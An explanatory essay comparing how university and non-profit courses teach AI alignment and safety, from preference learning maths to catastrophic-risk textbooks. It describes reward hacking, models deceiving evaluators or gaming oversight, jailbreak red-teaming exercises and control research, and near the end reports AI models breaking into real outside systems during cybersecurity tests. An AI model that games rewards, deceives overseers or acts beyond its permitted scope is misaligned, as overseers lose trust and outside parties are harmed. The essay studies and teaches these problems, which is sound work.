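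In *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey led from Peking University, Ji, Qiu and colleagues include human values in the aim as well as intentions. They say that alignment concerns a system's objectives more than its capabilities. A bad objective may only be a nuisance in a weak system but can do serious damage in a capable one, so progress in AI can make the problem worse. On this view, the people who train models are mainly responsible for acting, and a solution is a training method together with evidence that it has worked.

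### How the courses state the problem

In most machine-learning courses, the teacher supplies the objective, such as a low error rate on a set of labelled images, and students look for a model that meets it. In *AI Alignment* (CS 690S, 2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Scott Niekum teaches how hard it is to specify or learn the objective itself. He surveys how researchers have tried to design objectives and control behaviour, rather than adopt one definition of alignment. After an overview, sixteen classes deal mostly with how a system acquires an objective from people. The remaining seven cover interpretability, unlearning, AI risks, red-teaming, adversarial robustness, deception and the oversight of systems whose work people can't easily judge.

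Daniel Brown's University of Utah course *Human-AI Alignment* (CS 6960, probably taught in autumn 2023, judging by its calendar) is about getting AI systems to do "what we, as humans, actually want them to do". The humans in question are often people working with robots. Students read about people who train the controller of a prosthetic limb, and four classes cover shared control and interfaces that adapt to their users. One class near the end covers catastrophic risk.

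A graduate course at the University of Toronto in early 2024 instead spent roughly its first half on idealised models of powerful systems, such as a planner that always finds the best plan. Such models are unrealistic, but students can prove how they would behave, then change an assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds. The second half covered practical methods for language models. The teacher believed it was only the fifth time that a major university had taught alignment as a regular course, and three of the other four courses had begun within the previous six months.

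At Peking University, Yaodong Yang and Yixin Zhu teach "Large Language Models and Alignment" to advanced undergraduates and graduate students. Tsinghua University also lists the course. In *Teaching*, Zhu summarises it as covering theory, algorithms and hardware for language models, "accelerated computing, and more". Despite the title, this sounds like a course on building language models that includes alignment, and it is unclear from the summary how much of the term is spent on alignment.

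BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs online courses, gives each main unit of its alignment course a guiding question. In unit 1, participants discuss how and why people might build future AI systems, and in unit 2, why it is difficult to make such systems do what we want. Unit 3, on training from human or AI feedback, explains why today's systems mostly do what we want. The next three units cover ways this approach could stop working. Human feedback may not work for more powerful models (unit 4), models may game the methods of oversight (unit 5), and people may not understand how the models work internally (unit 6). Unit 7 covers measuring and reducing the risks of deployment, and unit 8 covers how to contribute to the field. Participants spend units 9 to 12 testing, developing and publishing a project.

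The readings for unit 2, BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?*, are more alarming than the unit titles suggest. The seven main readings include "How we could stumble into AI catastrophe" and "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning". The best-known technical papers on wrongly learned goals are optional. BlueDot Impact (2023) ran an earlier version of the course, by the researcher Richard Ngo, that went straight from an introduction to machine learning to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people in all areas).

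### Copying people and inferring their goals

Niekum and Brown both start with demonstration, the most obvious way to convey an intention. In behavioural cloning, a system learns to predict what a person would do in each situation. One of Brown's readings describes ALVINN, a neural network from the late 1980s that learned to steer a vehicle from a human driver's examples.

Errors build up in cloning. If a copy has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, it has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one (0.99^100). A mistake may put it in a situation the driver never demonstrated, such as halfway off the road, where it is more likely to make another. A method called DAgger, also on Brown's reading list, reduces the problem by letting the system act, asking the person what they would have done in the situations it reached, and training it on the answers.

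Copying a driver's actions also doesn't reveal what the driver was trying to do. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses this by searching for a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, under which the driver's behaviour would be close to the best possible. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A driver who slows down near a school may care about children, fuel or a speed camera, and a system that infers the wrong motive will behave badly on a street without cameras. A reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour. Bayesian methods handle this ambiguity by keeping a probability for each candidate reward function instead of choosing one. Niekum spends a class on these methods, and Brown sets them as homework.

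### Learning from comparisons

For language models, the central method is fine-tuning on preferences, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback. *对齐与 RL 后训练* ("Alignment and Post-Training with Reinforcement Learning"), a lecture from a Chinese course on large models, describes this as a change from rewarding a model for resembling its training data to rewarding it for producing what people choose.

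The method assumes that every answer has a numerical reward r, and that people usually but not always pick the answer with the higher one:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in rewards, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change the probabilities.

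Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to estimate r. For each comparison, the penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the labeller's choice. If it scores A one point above B and the labeller picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the labeller picks B, the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty over many comparisons.

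The developers then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets how much the drift costs. In the ideal solution, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β). A small β therefore lets the rewards dominate.

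*Fine-tuning and Alignment* (Heintz, 2026), a lecture at Linköping University in Sweden, also lists direct preference optimisation. This method rearranges the formula for the ideal solution so that developers can fit the language model to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. The language model still learns whatever mistakes the labellers made.

### How reward hacking arises

Suppose labellers compare answers to questions that are too hard for them to check. They choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 73% of the time, so the reward model learns to score the wrong answer one point higher. The starting model gives the confident wrong answer 10% of the time and the hesitant correct one 90% of the time.

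Training multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by e^(1/β), according to the formula above. The share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 23% when β is 1, to 45% when β is 1/2, and to 86% when β is 1/4. The average reward also rises each time, so developers who watched only the reward would see steady improvement while accuracy fell from 90% to 14%.

This is reward hacking, and it happened even though the procedure worked as designed. The reward model accurately describes the labellers' choices, and the language model learned to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raising β limits the damage but also useful changes to the language model. According to Ji and colleagues, the gap between measured and true reward often opens abruptly, and more capable systems tend to exploit a faulty reward more. They trace faulty rewards to labellers' biases, rewards that oversimplify the task,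 and bugs in simulators. They also warn that a system might tamper with the source of its reward, for instance by producing answers that people find hard to judge.

Even a correct reward may teach the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a simple video game, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. During training, the agent had earned the same reward whether it pursued the coin or the end of the level. It could still play well but pursued the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Ji and colleagues see the same ambiguity in systems that learn from feedback, because doing what people intend may look identical during training to winning their approval by any means.

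Many courses divide these problems into outer alignment (whether the reward expresses the intention) and inner alignment (whether the trained system pursues what the reward expresses). *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a programme run by the student group MIT AI Alignment, spends a week on each. Ji and colleagues avoid the terms because people use them inconsistently, and admit that the failures can be hard to tell apart. For example, a chatbot trained to be harmless might give a detailed but harmful answer because it learned the wrong goal, or because labellers gave high marks to detail.

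### Why courses add oversight and interpretability

The labellers in the example failed because they could not check the answers. Scalable oversight is research on how to give good feedback on work that people cannot readily evaluate. One method splits a large task into parts small enough for a person to check. In another, called debate, two models argue for different answers and a person judges between them, on the theory that a flaw is easier to recognise when someone points it out than to find unaided. The 2023 BlueDot course had a unit on splitting tasks and another on adversarial methods.

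Niekum also devotes a class to replacing human feedback with feedback from a model. This makes comparisons cheaper, but if the grading model favours confident answers as the labellers do, it will make the same mistake on a larger scale.

These courses teach interpretability because a system's behaviour is limited evidence of its goal. The CoinRun agent passes every test in which the coin stays at the end of the level, and a language model that deceived its evaluators could pass their tests too. Studying a network's internals might reveal what it responds to. BlueDot Impact devotes a unit to interpretability, and Niekum devotes a class to it. BlueDot and MIT AI Alignment also cover control, research on restricting what a model can do when its developers are not sure they can trust it.

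### The RICE framework

Ji and colleagues collect most of this material under four principles, abbreviated to RICE. The version of 27 February 2024 defines them as follows.

- *Robustness*: the system works reliably in varied situations, including unforeseen ones and deliberate attacks.
- *Interpretability*: people can understand its reasoning, and it doesn't conceal that reasoning.
- *Controllability*: people can direct the system and intervene when they need to.
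- *Ethicality*: it respects the norms and values of human society.

Ji and colleagues describe the principles as intermediate objectives for alignment. They cover much of what other courses teach as separate subjects, including defence against jailbreaks (under robustness) and bias against particular groups (under ethicality). The principles can also conflict. For example, a system that obeys every order from its operator is easy to control, but it will respect social norms only as well as the operator does.

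The survey separates making a system aligned from finding out whether it is. "Forward alignment" consists of training the system from feedback and training it for conditions that differ from the training data. "Backward alignment" consists of assurance (safety tests, red-teaming and interpretability) and governance (government rules, companies' own controls and outside audits). Ji and colleagues draw the process as a cycle because what evaluators learn changes the requirements for the next round of training. Assurance continues throughout a system's life, including before and during training.

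A chart in the survey matches methods to the principles they serve. Learning from human feedback mainly serves controllability and ethicality, and secondarily robustness. Adversarial training mainly serves robustness. A course that taught only learning from human feedback would therefore leave gaps.

### How far Chinese teaching uses it

Yang, the survey's corresponding author, also teaches the Peking course, though this doesn't establish that the lectures follow RICE. *对齐的理论、技术与评估 (Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment)* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) explains the four principles to beginners in Chinese and points them to a website with tutorials. Ji, Qiu and colleagues presented it at the national conference on computational linguistics. Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center*, the page of a project in Shanghai, lists RICE among the achievements of Yang's team.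 Yang has also led alignment work on several Chinese language models, including Baichuan2, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*.

Peking University also teaches alignment without the RICE framework. Its *Introduction to Foundation Models* (2025) has a single lecture called "Alignment", which covers fine-tuning on examples, human feedback and a reinforcement learning algorithm. It follows lectures on how to fine-tune and run models efficiently. Some lecturers elsewhere in China use a shorter standard from American research, that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. RICE is prominent in Yang's circle, but there is little evidence that it has become the usual syllabus in China.

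The survey is not especially Chinese in content either. It has authors in Britain and the United States, most of the research it discusses is in English, and its discussion of safety beyond alignment draws on a 2023 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Usable models now, or stronger ones later

Many teachers of language models treat alignment as the step that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A heading in the slides from National Taiwan University's *「預訓練–對齊」(Pretrain-Alignment) 範式的強大與極限* ("The Power and Limits of the Pretrain–Alignment Paradigm") describes a pretrained model as simply unusable. When asked what machine learning is, such a model gives a definition and then repeats it, but it behaves very differently after alignment. Heintz's lecture is similarly practical and covers alignment alongside pruning and distillation, which make a model smaller.

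BlueDot Impact, MIT AI Alignment and the first half of the Toronto course put more weight on systems that could outdo their overseers. They also teach human feedback, but mainly as a method that may fail as models become more capable. Niekum's course has elements of both approaches. He gives "both safety and practicality" as reasons for alignment, and the course moves from copying demonstrations to deception in one term.

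Both kinds of course can teach the same technique, so a lecture on human feedback doesn't show which problem the teacher has in mind. The topic that follows it is a better clue. Heintz goes on to compression, while BlueDot participants go on to scalable oversight. A model that follows instructions well may also follow dangerous instructions well, so a model can be useful without being safe. In HKUST's *Safe and Value Alignment Towards Large AI Models* (2024), the announcement of a talk in Hong Kong, Yang asks whether alignment "inherently" makes language models safer.

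The course at BIMSA, an institute in Beijing, covers both attacks and alignment, and consisted of five meetings of just under two and a half hours each in April 2025. Alexey Zaytsev began with the structure and training of language models and scheduled alignment last. The detailed plan for the last lecture covers human feedback, training from written rules, the trade-offs between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the limits of current methods. The course's shorter list of lectures instead gives the fifth topic as alternatives to the transformer (the network design behind most language models), which may have replaced alignment.

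Teaching alignment together with attacks makes technical sense. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and Zaytsev's lecture on attacks includes the vulnerabilities that fine-tuning creates. A student who studied only alignment might assume the refusals are permanent.

### What students have to do

At UMass, a programming project counts for 40% of the mark. Niekum expects it to include a new idea, experimental results and about half as much material as a conference paper. Students also complete programming assignments and, before each class, submit a critique of the readings that identifies a strength, a weakness and an idea for further work. They may use generative AI for everything except the short in-class quizzes, which test whether they have relied on it too much.

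Brown's three homework assignments cover copying demonstrations, inferring a reward from behaviour, and learning from human feedback, in that order. Students then do a research project. Brown devotes one class to existential risk, but the homework concerns systems that a student can build in a few weeks.

At Stanford, Diyi Yang has students in *Learning from Human Preferences* label their own preferences and then adapt a language model to them. By doing the labellers' work themselves, students can see that it is hard to choose between two mediocre answers, and that this makes the reward model's training data inconsistent.

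The independent programmes require less assessed coding and more discussion. MIT AI Alignment sets no work outside its weekly meetings. Each of the six units in BlueDot Impact's 30-hour course, *Technical AI Safety*, has two or three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour discussion. The course is also openly a route into jobs, as BlueDot staff look for promising participants, introduce them to employers and offer grants. Graduates can apply to a separate programme to complete a project.

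### Whose intentions?

"What people intend" does not fully specify a goal, because people want different things, and even one person may want incompatible things. Ji and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, list instructions, underlying wishes and preferences revealed by behaviour as different things that "intention" can mean. For example, a gambler who is trying to quit might ask a chatbot for tonight's betting odds. The gambler's instruction and past behaviour both favour supplying the odds, but the underlying wish is to stop gambling.

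Disagreement between people is harder still, and the standard method can hide it. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer brief answers and 40% prefer long ones. A reward model trained on all their choices scores brief answers about 0.41 higher. If the starting model gave each kind half the time, after training with β at 1 it gives brief answers 60% of the time, which matches the vote, but with β at 0.1 it gives them 98% of the time. The minority's preference almost disappears, even though every vote counted equally. This may not matter much for length, but labellers also disagree about religion, politics and what counts as offensive.

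Sometimes no set of rewards can represent a group's majority preferences. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A–B–C from best to worst, a third rank them B–C–A, and a third rank them C–A–B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Rewards lie on a single scale, so they cannot put A above B, B above C and C above A. *Alignment for LLMs*, a tutorial at the large machine-learning conference ICML, includes methods that drop this scale and look for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest rival. Here, that policy gives each answer a third of the time, and no other policy would beat it more than half the time.

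Ji and colleagues accept that universally consistent human values may not exist, and suggest starting from values that recur across cultures. They cite surveys in 20 countries in which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten such values, but caution that such findings may not hold for other times and cultures. They also recommend social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences. The Toronto course included work on using it with language models. These methods can make aggregation fairer, but someone must still decide whose preferences to collect and which requests to refuse regardless of the vote.

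Diyi Yang's homework suggests another answer, which is to give each user a model that fits their own preferences. This works well for response length, but less well when the model's output affects someone else, such as when a landlord uses it to choose between tenants.

Brown gives ethics one class late in the term. None of BlueDot's unit titles mentions whose intentions count, though its participants may well discuss it. Researchers who worry mainly about future systems often argue that this question can wait, because if nobody can make a powerful system reliably pursue anyone's intentions, it matters little whose intentions its developers choose. That argument is a reasonable way to set priorities for research on loss of control, but it is much less convincing for current chatbots, because human feedback already works well enough that the choice of labellers affects what many users read.

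Some teachers build their courses around the disputed question. In *AI Alignment and Data Governance*, a course at Hong Kong Baptist University, students debate fair uses of data, study bias on large digital platforms and assess AI systems with auditing tools.

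## Safety as preventing catastrophe for society

Some courses treat a harm as a safety problem, whatever its cause, if it could spread across a whole society and would be hard to reverse. These courses cover attackers and misaligned systems, but also arms races and careless management. The people who must act include company directors, legislators and diplomats as well as engineers.

Irreversibility matters because people usually make technology safer by trial and error. If a bank's fraud detector blocks honest customers, the bank can compensate them and retrain the model. Nobody can repair the harm of an engineered pandemic that way, so precautions must be in place before the first failure. Teachers must therefore reason about events that have never happened, and much of the controversy over this definition is about how well anyone can do that.

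### Hendrycks's textbook

Hendrycks explains this definition in full in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. He focuses on "serious, large-scale, and sometimes irreversible threats" from advanced AI that societies are not ready to face. The book went online in 2024, and CRC Press's print edition is dated 2025. It assumes no background in AI or philosophy. Hendrycks thinks most people approach AI risk with unstated models of how the world works, and he wants to replace these with explicit ones from engineering, economics, biology and other disciplines.

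The book has three parts. "AI and Societal-Scale Risks" contains an overview of catastrophic risks and an introduction to machine learning. "Safety" has chapters on single AI systems, safety engineering and complex systems. "Ethics and Society" covers the values an AI system should promote, collective action problems (in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off) and governance.

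Page counts are a rough guide to priorities. Collective action problems get 84 pages, more than any other topic, and single AI systems get 61. Adversarial examples get about four pages, compared with two chapters in the Fudan textbook.

The book also has a free online course. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), participants spend about five hours a week on small-group discussion for nine weeks, then four weeks on a project. The projects the organisers singled out in 2025 included a detector for hijacked multi-agent systems and a study of whether China would centralise its computing power.

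### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks traces catastrophic risks to four sources: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. He includes bioterrorism, the deliberate release of AI agents, persuasive AIs and the concentration of power under malicious use. Including the concentration of power broadens the usual idea of misuse, since the culprit may be a government or a company instead of a criminal.

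The AI race can be military or corporate, and it can end badly even if nobody wants a catastrophe. Suppose two companies each choose between careful testing and a quick release. If both test, each earns 3 units, and if both hurry, each earns 2. If only one hurries, it earns 4 and its careful rival earns 1. Each company earns one unit more by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and earn 2 instead of 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Hendrycks discusses for more than twenty pages. The members of the public who would suffer from an accident have no say in either company's choice.

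The result can change if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. If each company tests carefully until the other cheats, and rushes from then on, a company that cheats gains 1 in that round but loses 1 in every later round. Careful testing is worthwhile as long as there is at least an even chance of another round after each one. However, if the companies believe that whoever builds the most powerful system will win for good, they may not expect another round, and would then have no reason to cooperate.

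Organisational risks are accidents in organisations that build or use AI, such as a laboratory leak or a warning that nobody passes on. The rogue AI category covers much the same topics as the alignment courses, namely proxy gaming (close to what other courses call reward hacking), goal drift, power-seeking and deception.

These categories describe causes, and a single disaster can have several. For example, a company in a hurry may guard its model's weights badly, thieves may steal them, and a terrorist may use the stolen model. Hendrycks discusses such connections at the end of the chapter. The taxonomy therefore works better as a checklist than as a way to sort risks into separate groups and count them.

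### Breaking a risk into components

Hendrycks's chapter on safety engineering begins with some distinctions. A failure mode is a way in which a system can fail, a hazard is a source of possible harm, and a threat is a hazard that involves hostile intent. The classic risk equation multiplies each hazard's probability by its severity and adds up the results. The disaster risk equation includes two more factors, so that for each hazard

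risk = probability × severity × exposure × vulnerability.

Exposure is the extent to which people or property come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them.

Take an invented example. An AI agent runs the water treatment for a region of a million people, and each year there is a 2% chance that it adds far too much of a chemical. The severity is the million people whom the fault could reach. Half of them would drink the water before a warning arrived, and a tenth of those who drank it would fall ill. The expected toll is

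0.02 × 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1,000 illnesses a year.

If the developers halve the chance of a fault, the toll falls to 500. The water company could reduce it to 200 without any change to the AI system by installing an alarm that cuts exposure from 0.5 to 0.1. A course that covers only the model would leave out that remedy.

Past records are a poor guide to risk when most of the expected harm comes from rare events. Suppose faulty navigation software kills ten people every year, while a collapse of the food supply has one chance in a thousand each year of killing a million. The collapse kills 1,000 people a year on average, a hundred times as many as the software, yet ten years of records would have a 99% chance of containing no collapse. Hendrycks devotes eighteen pages to rare, extreme events and to "black swans", which people did not foresee.

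The chapter's design principles include defence in depth, the use of several imperfect layers of protection. If three independent safeguards each miss one dangerous output in ten, one in a thousand gets past all three. But if there is also a 5% chance that a single cause, such as a stolen administrator's password, has disabled all three, the chance of a miss rises to about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. A fourth safeguard behind the same password would hardly help.

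### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Some accidents happen even though every component works as designed. For example, many investment funds might use AI systems that sell when prices fall. After a small dip, they would all sell, pushing prices down further and triggering more sales. An engineer who tested one of these systems alone would find nothing wrong with it. Hendrycks teaches methods, such as fault trees, that trace an accident back to component failures, and then discusses their limits.

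The next chapter applies this way of thinking to AI more generally. In a complex system, the parts interact so much that studying each one separately reveals little about the whole. Hendrycks treats both deep-learning models and the societies around them as complex systems, which helps him explain why it is hard to predict how an AI system will respond to outside pressure and hard to control goals that emerge in it. Remedies can also backfire. For example, if a regulator made every fund install the same safeguard, one flaw in it could freeze the whole market.

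Hendrycks says the chapter gives readers a useful vocabulary, which seems fair. Students learn what to worry about when they change a complex system, but the chapter gives them no measure comparable to the success rates that attack-and-defence courses use to tell whether a remedy has worked.

### Harvard's CS 2881R

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, first taught the graduate course CS 2881R in autumn 2025. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, which he wrote for prospective students, Barak (2025) says there is "a significant chance" that AI will profoundly change the world. While planning the course, he posted a *Call for suggestions* in which he listed ways AI could go wrong: malfunction, misuse, societal upheaval, an arms race, surveillance, bias, misalignment and loss of control. He also hoped to draw lessons from aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control.

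*CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) covers a similar range to Hendrycks's, but for different students. Barak asks for proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory, and the ability to train a basic neural network. Barak's (2026) lecture notes show that the opening weeks changed considerably in the second year.

| Week | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | Introduction |
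| 2 | Modern language-model training | Cyber capabilities |
| 3 | Adversarial robustness, jailbreaks, prompt injection, security | Modern language-model training and inference |
| 4 | Model specifications and compliance | Recursive self-improvement and AI trajectories |
| 5 | Content policies | Economics of AI |
| 6 | Recursive self-improvement | Grading, reward hacking and alignment |

The other seven sessions in 2025 covered capabilities and safety; scheming, reward hacking and deception; economic impacts; interpretability; emotional reliance and persuasion; military and surveillance uses; and possible futures for AI by 2035.

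In 2026 Barak moved economics from week 9 to week 5, and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI) from week 6 to week 4. The 2025 course covered the rules that companies write for their models in weeks 4 and 5, but the first six weeks of the 2026 course have no sessions on them. Nicholas Carlini, who devised some of the best-known attacks on defended models, lectured in both years. His 2025 session was about attacks on models and how to secure them, while the title of his 2026 session, "Cyber Capabilities", suggests more attention to what models can do to other computer systems.

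Recursive self-improvement is the most speculative of these topics, and the 2025 reading list included arguments on both sides. Students read Tom Davidson and colleagues on how an "intelligence explosion" might unfold. The further readings included a review of the arguments about explosive economic growth and an essay called "The Case Against the Singularity".

Each 2025 session was meant to include an experiment by a group of students. In the security session, a red team built jailbreaks while a blue team examined how a model's responses changed with how much it reasoned. For the session on deception, Barak proposed showing how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead a model to lie. Barak encourages students to use generative AI for their assignments and expects more ambitious work in return.

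Applicants to Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* in 2025 had to complete "Homework Zero" to get a place. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, who took the course, explain that the assignment involved replicating research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Students finished with a research project. One group studied how a model can pick up another model's hidden trait, such as a preference for owls, from lists of numbers the other model produced.

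These assignments concern today's models and students can finish them within a term, although people often study such failures because they fear what stronger models might do. *Reflections on TA'ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, urges other universities to run similar courses and is partly a guide to the logistics. In the course evaluation by Harvard (2025), students gave the course an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department, though only 44 of the 65 students responded.

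Barak also works for OpenAI, and the course page warns students about the possible conflict of interest. He adds that he would count it as a success if graduates worked on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. Eight of the ten guest lecturers on the 2025 schedule came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the other two came from Redwood Research and Apollo Research. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak explains that he has a higher "hit rate" when he invites OpenAI staff and knows better which of them would suit the course.

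Company researchers can describe systems that outsiders have never seen, which is valuable to students, but they are less likely to argue that their employers should not build such systems. Nobody on the 2025 guest list came from a government or a civil rights group. The speakers in the first weeks of 2026 were more varied and included the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI.

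*Mathematics for AI Safety*, a 2026–27 graduate course from Fields Academy in Canada, suggests Hendrycks's book as reading and lists Barak's lecture notes. Its lectures include formal verification and decision theory, so it presents these materials alongside a much more mathematical idea of what a solution looks like.

### A French textbook and a course on strategy

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) publishes a free online textbook in English, *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024). It introduces the subject through the rapid growth of AI capabilities and what present decisions about development will mean for humanity. Hendrycks describes the catastrophes before explaining how AI works and how fast it is improving. Grey and Segerie (2024) turn to risks only in *Chapter 02*, after a chapter on trends in computing power, data and algorithms, and they argue from those trends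 that capabilities will keep growing. A reader who doubts the trends will therefore doubt the Atlas sooner than Hendrycks's book, much of which would apply to any dangerous technology.

The Atlas is also more technical than Hendrycks's book. Its description on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, says that it examines the research agendas of particular laboratories in more depth, and that Hendrycks has only one chapter on single AI systems, which deals mainly with risks. Hendrycks's table of contents supports this, since the section on techniques for controlling AI systems is about two pages long. The Atlas is intended for students to read before they join specialised research programmes such as ARENA and MATS.

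Even so, the French authors treat safety as broader than alignment. *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, a draft chapter for the Atlas, presents alignment as one of several classes of strategy. Its author sees no major breakthrough in alignment over the previous year, but thinks people already have a good idea of what to do about misuse and systemic risks. In the author's view, the obstacle there is often that nobody has put known measures into practice.

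Besides its alignment course, which covers a different part of the subject, BlueDot Impact runs a free 25-hour course called *AGI Strategy*. *AGI Strategy* is meant for people who doubt that the developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have planned seriously for a good outcome. It defines the problem as a transition that is already under way without adequate preparation. Participants spend the last unit choosing a focus and making their own plan, whereas Hendrycks mainly wants readers to be able to analyse risks.

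In an earlier version of the course, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* offered participants four dangers to study: power concentration, gradual disempowerment (a slow loss of human influence), catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. The readings included "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" and an article on how a small group might use AI to seize power. Participants then designed three layers of defence to prevent dangerous training, constrain dangerous capabilities and help society withstand whatever the first two layers failed to stop.

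The staff chose this layered approach after talking to more than fifty experts who disagreed about the remedy. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* explains that experts who were especially worried about bad actors tended towards central government control of AI training, while those who worried most about concentrated power preferred to spread training widely and make society more resilient. These aims conflict within the catastrophe-based definition, because a measure that keeps powerful models away from terrorists may also leave them in the hands of a would-be dictator. Hendrycks puts both dangers under malicious use, which makes the conflict easy to miss, though he returns to it in his governance chapter when he discusses who should have access to AI.

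A newer version of the course, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, has sessions on loss of control, authoritarianism, biological misuse, pacing AI development, and objections to the course's arguments.

### Who pays for and staffs this teaching

Grey and colleagues name Open Philanthropy, an American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, as the funder of the Atlas. It has also made grants to the Center for AI Safety and BlueDot Impact. The three organisations' courses and online books are free to students, so donors have to cover the cost. Harvard's course, by contrast, is part of an ordinary degree programme, although its teacher and many of its speakers also draw salaries from AI companies.

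A French textbook, an American textbook and a British non-profit's course have common funding, so they are not three independent national judgements that catastrophe is the central problem. Common funding does not make the material wrong, and the organisations behind it disagree on many points.

The teachers often come from the AI safety field. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, Markov Grey, the main author, used to write scripts for AI safety videos and explanations for another AI safety project. At BlueDot Impact, a facilitator with expertise in the subject leads discussions among about eight participants. These teachers know the arguments well, but they have usually found them convincing enough to build a career on, so a student may not meet an informed sceptic.

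Some of the organisations also campaign. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety led a public statement in November 2026 about the risks that Anthropic was taking. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates. The Center also publishes Hendrycks's newsletter, runs the online course and lobbies over the conduct of Anthropic, whose staff lecture at Harvard. Students should know about these connections, although they don't settle who is right about Anthropic.

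### Contested forecasts and present harms

Critics object that these courses rest on disputed forecasts and draw attention away from people AI already harms. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors made this argument against an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They said the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected how companies exploit workers and take data, and how power is concentrated in a few of them.

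The risk equation illustrates the objection about forecasts because it needs a probability for an event that has never happened. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a billion people and a present harm will kill 50,000 over the next decade. The expected deaths are equal if the catastrophe has a 0.005% chance of happening in that decade. Someone who puts the chance at 1% will consider the catastrophe 200 times as important as the present harm, and someone who puts it at 0.0001% will consider it a fiftieth as important. They disagree only about the probability, and there are no past catastrophes of this kind to check their estimates against.

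Society's attention to AI risks may not be fixed, but a course has limited time, so covering one topic leaves less room for others. Barak's early list of topics included bias, but none of the thirteen session titles in 2025 mentions it. Several sessions did cover harms that people already face, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, surveillance and the effects of AI on jobs, but the course gives little prominence to the discrimination that many critics have in mind.

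Hendrycks says he leaves out many present harms, including malfunctions, misinformation, privacy breaches and environmental damage, because others already cover them well. He does include about eleven pages on fairness. Dividing the work between books this way is reasonable, but it is less satisfactory for a student who takes only one course called "AI safety" and never reads the other books.

Some university teachers mix the two subjects more evenly. In his Stanford lecture slides, *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos compares several risk frameworks. He credits Hendrycks and colleagues with covering rogue AI, malicious use and the AI race but marks operational failures as missing. This is slightly unfair, since the organisational risks they cover include accidents, though they do leave everyday malfunctions to others. Another Stanford course (2025) has a session called "Needs for AI Safety Today: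 Beyond the Hype" and a later one on AI and mental health.

Defenders of the catastrophic definition can reply that a precaution does not require a precise forecast, since people insure their houses without knowing the exact chance of a fire. The reply is persuasive for cheap measures, such as an alarm in a waterworks, and for risks that informed people put at a few per cent. It is much weaker when a measure is expensive and the probability of catastrophe is little more than a guess.

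A pre-mortem is another way to avoid depending on a forecast. People imagine that a plan has failed and work out how it happened. Harvard's Kennedy School published a pre-mortem on catastrophic AI risk in 2026. Pazzanese (2026) reports in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that it sets out threats, vulnerabilities and possible steps, and warns that companies must act now. People can use a pre-mortem to find a weakness without agreeing on a probability, but it cannot show how much money or teaching time the weakness deserves.

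### What the events of 2026 changed

Part of the dispute became less hypothetical in 2026, when Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

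OpenAI also had breaches. In August, *When AI goes rogue* (Pazzanese, 2026) reported a computer security expert's view that the breaches at the two companies showed the need for regulation that balances safety with speed of development. Hiscott and Hendrycks note that by November, AI companies also faced lawsuits over loss of control.

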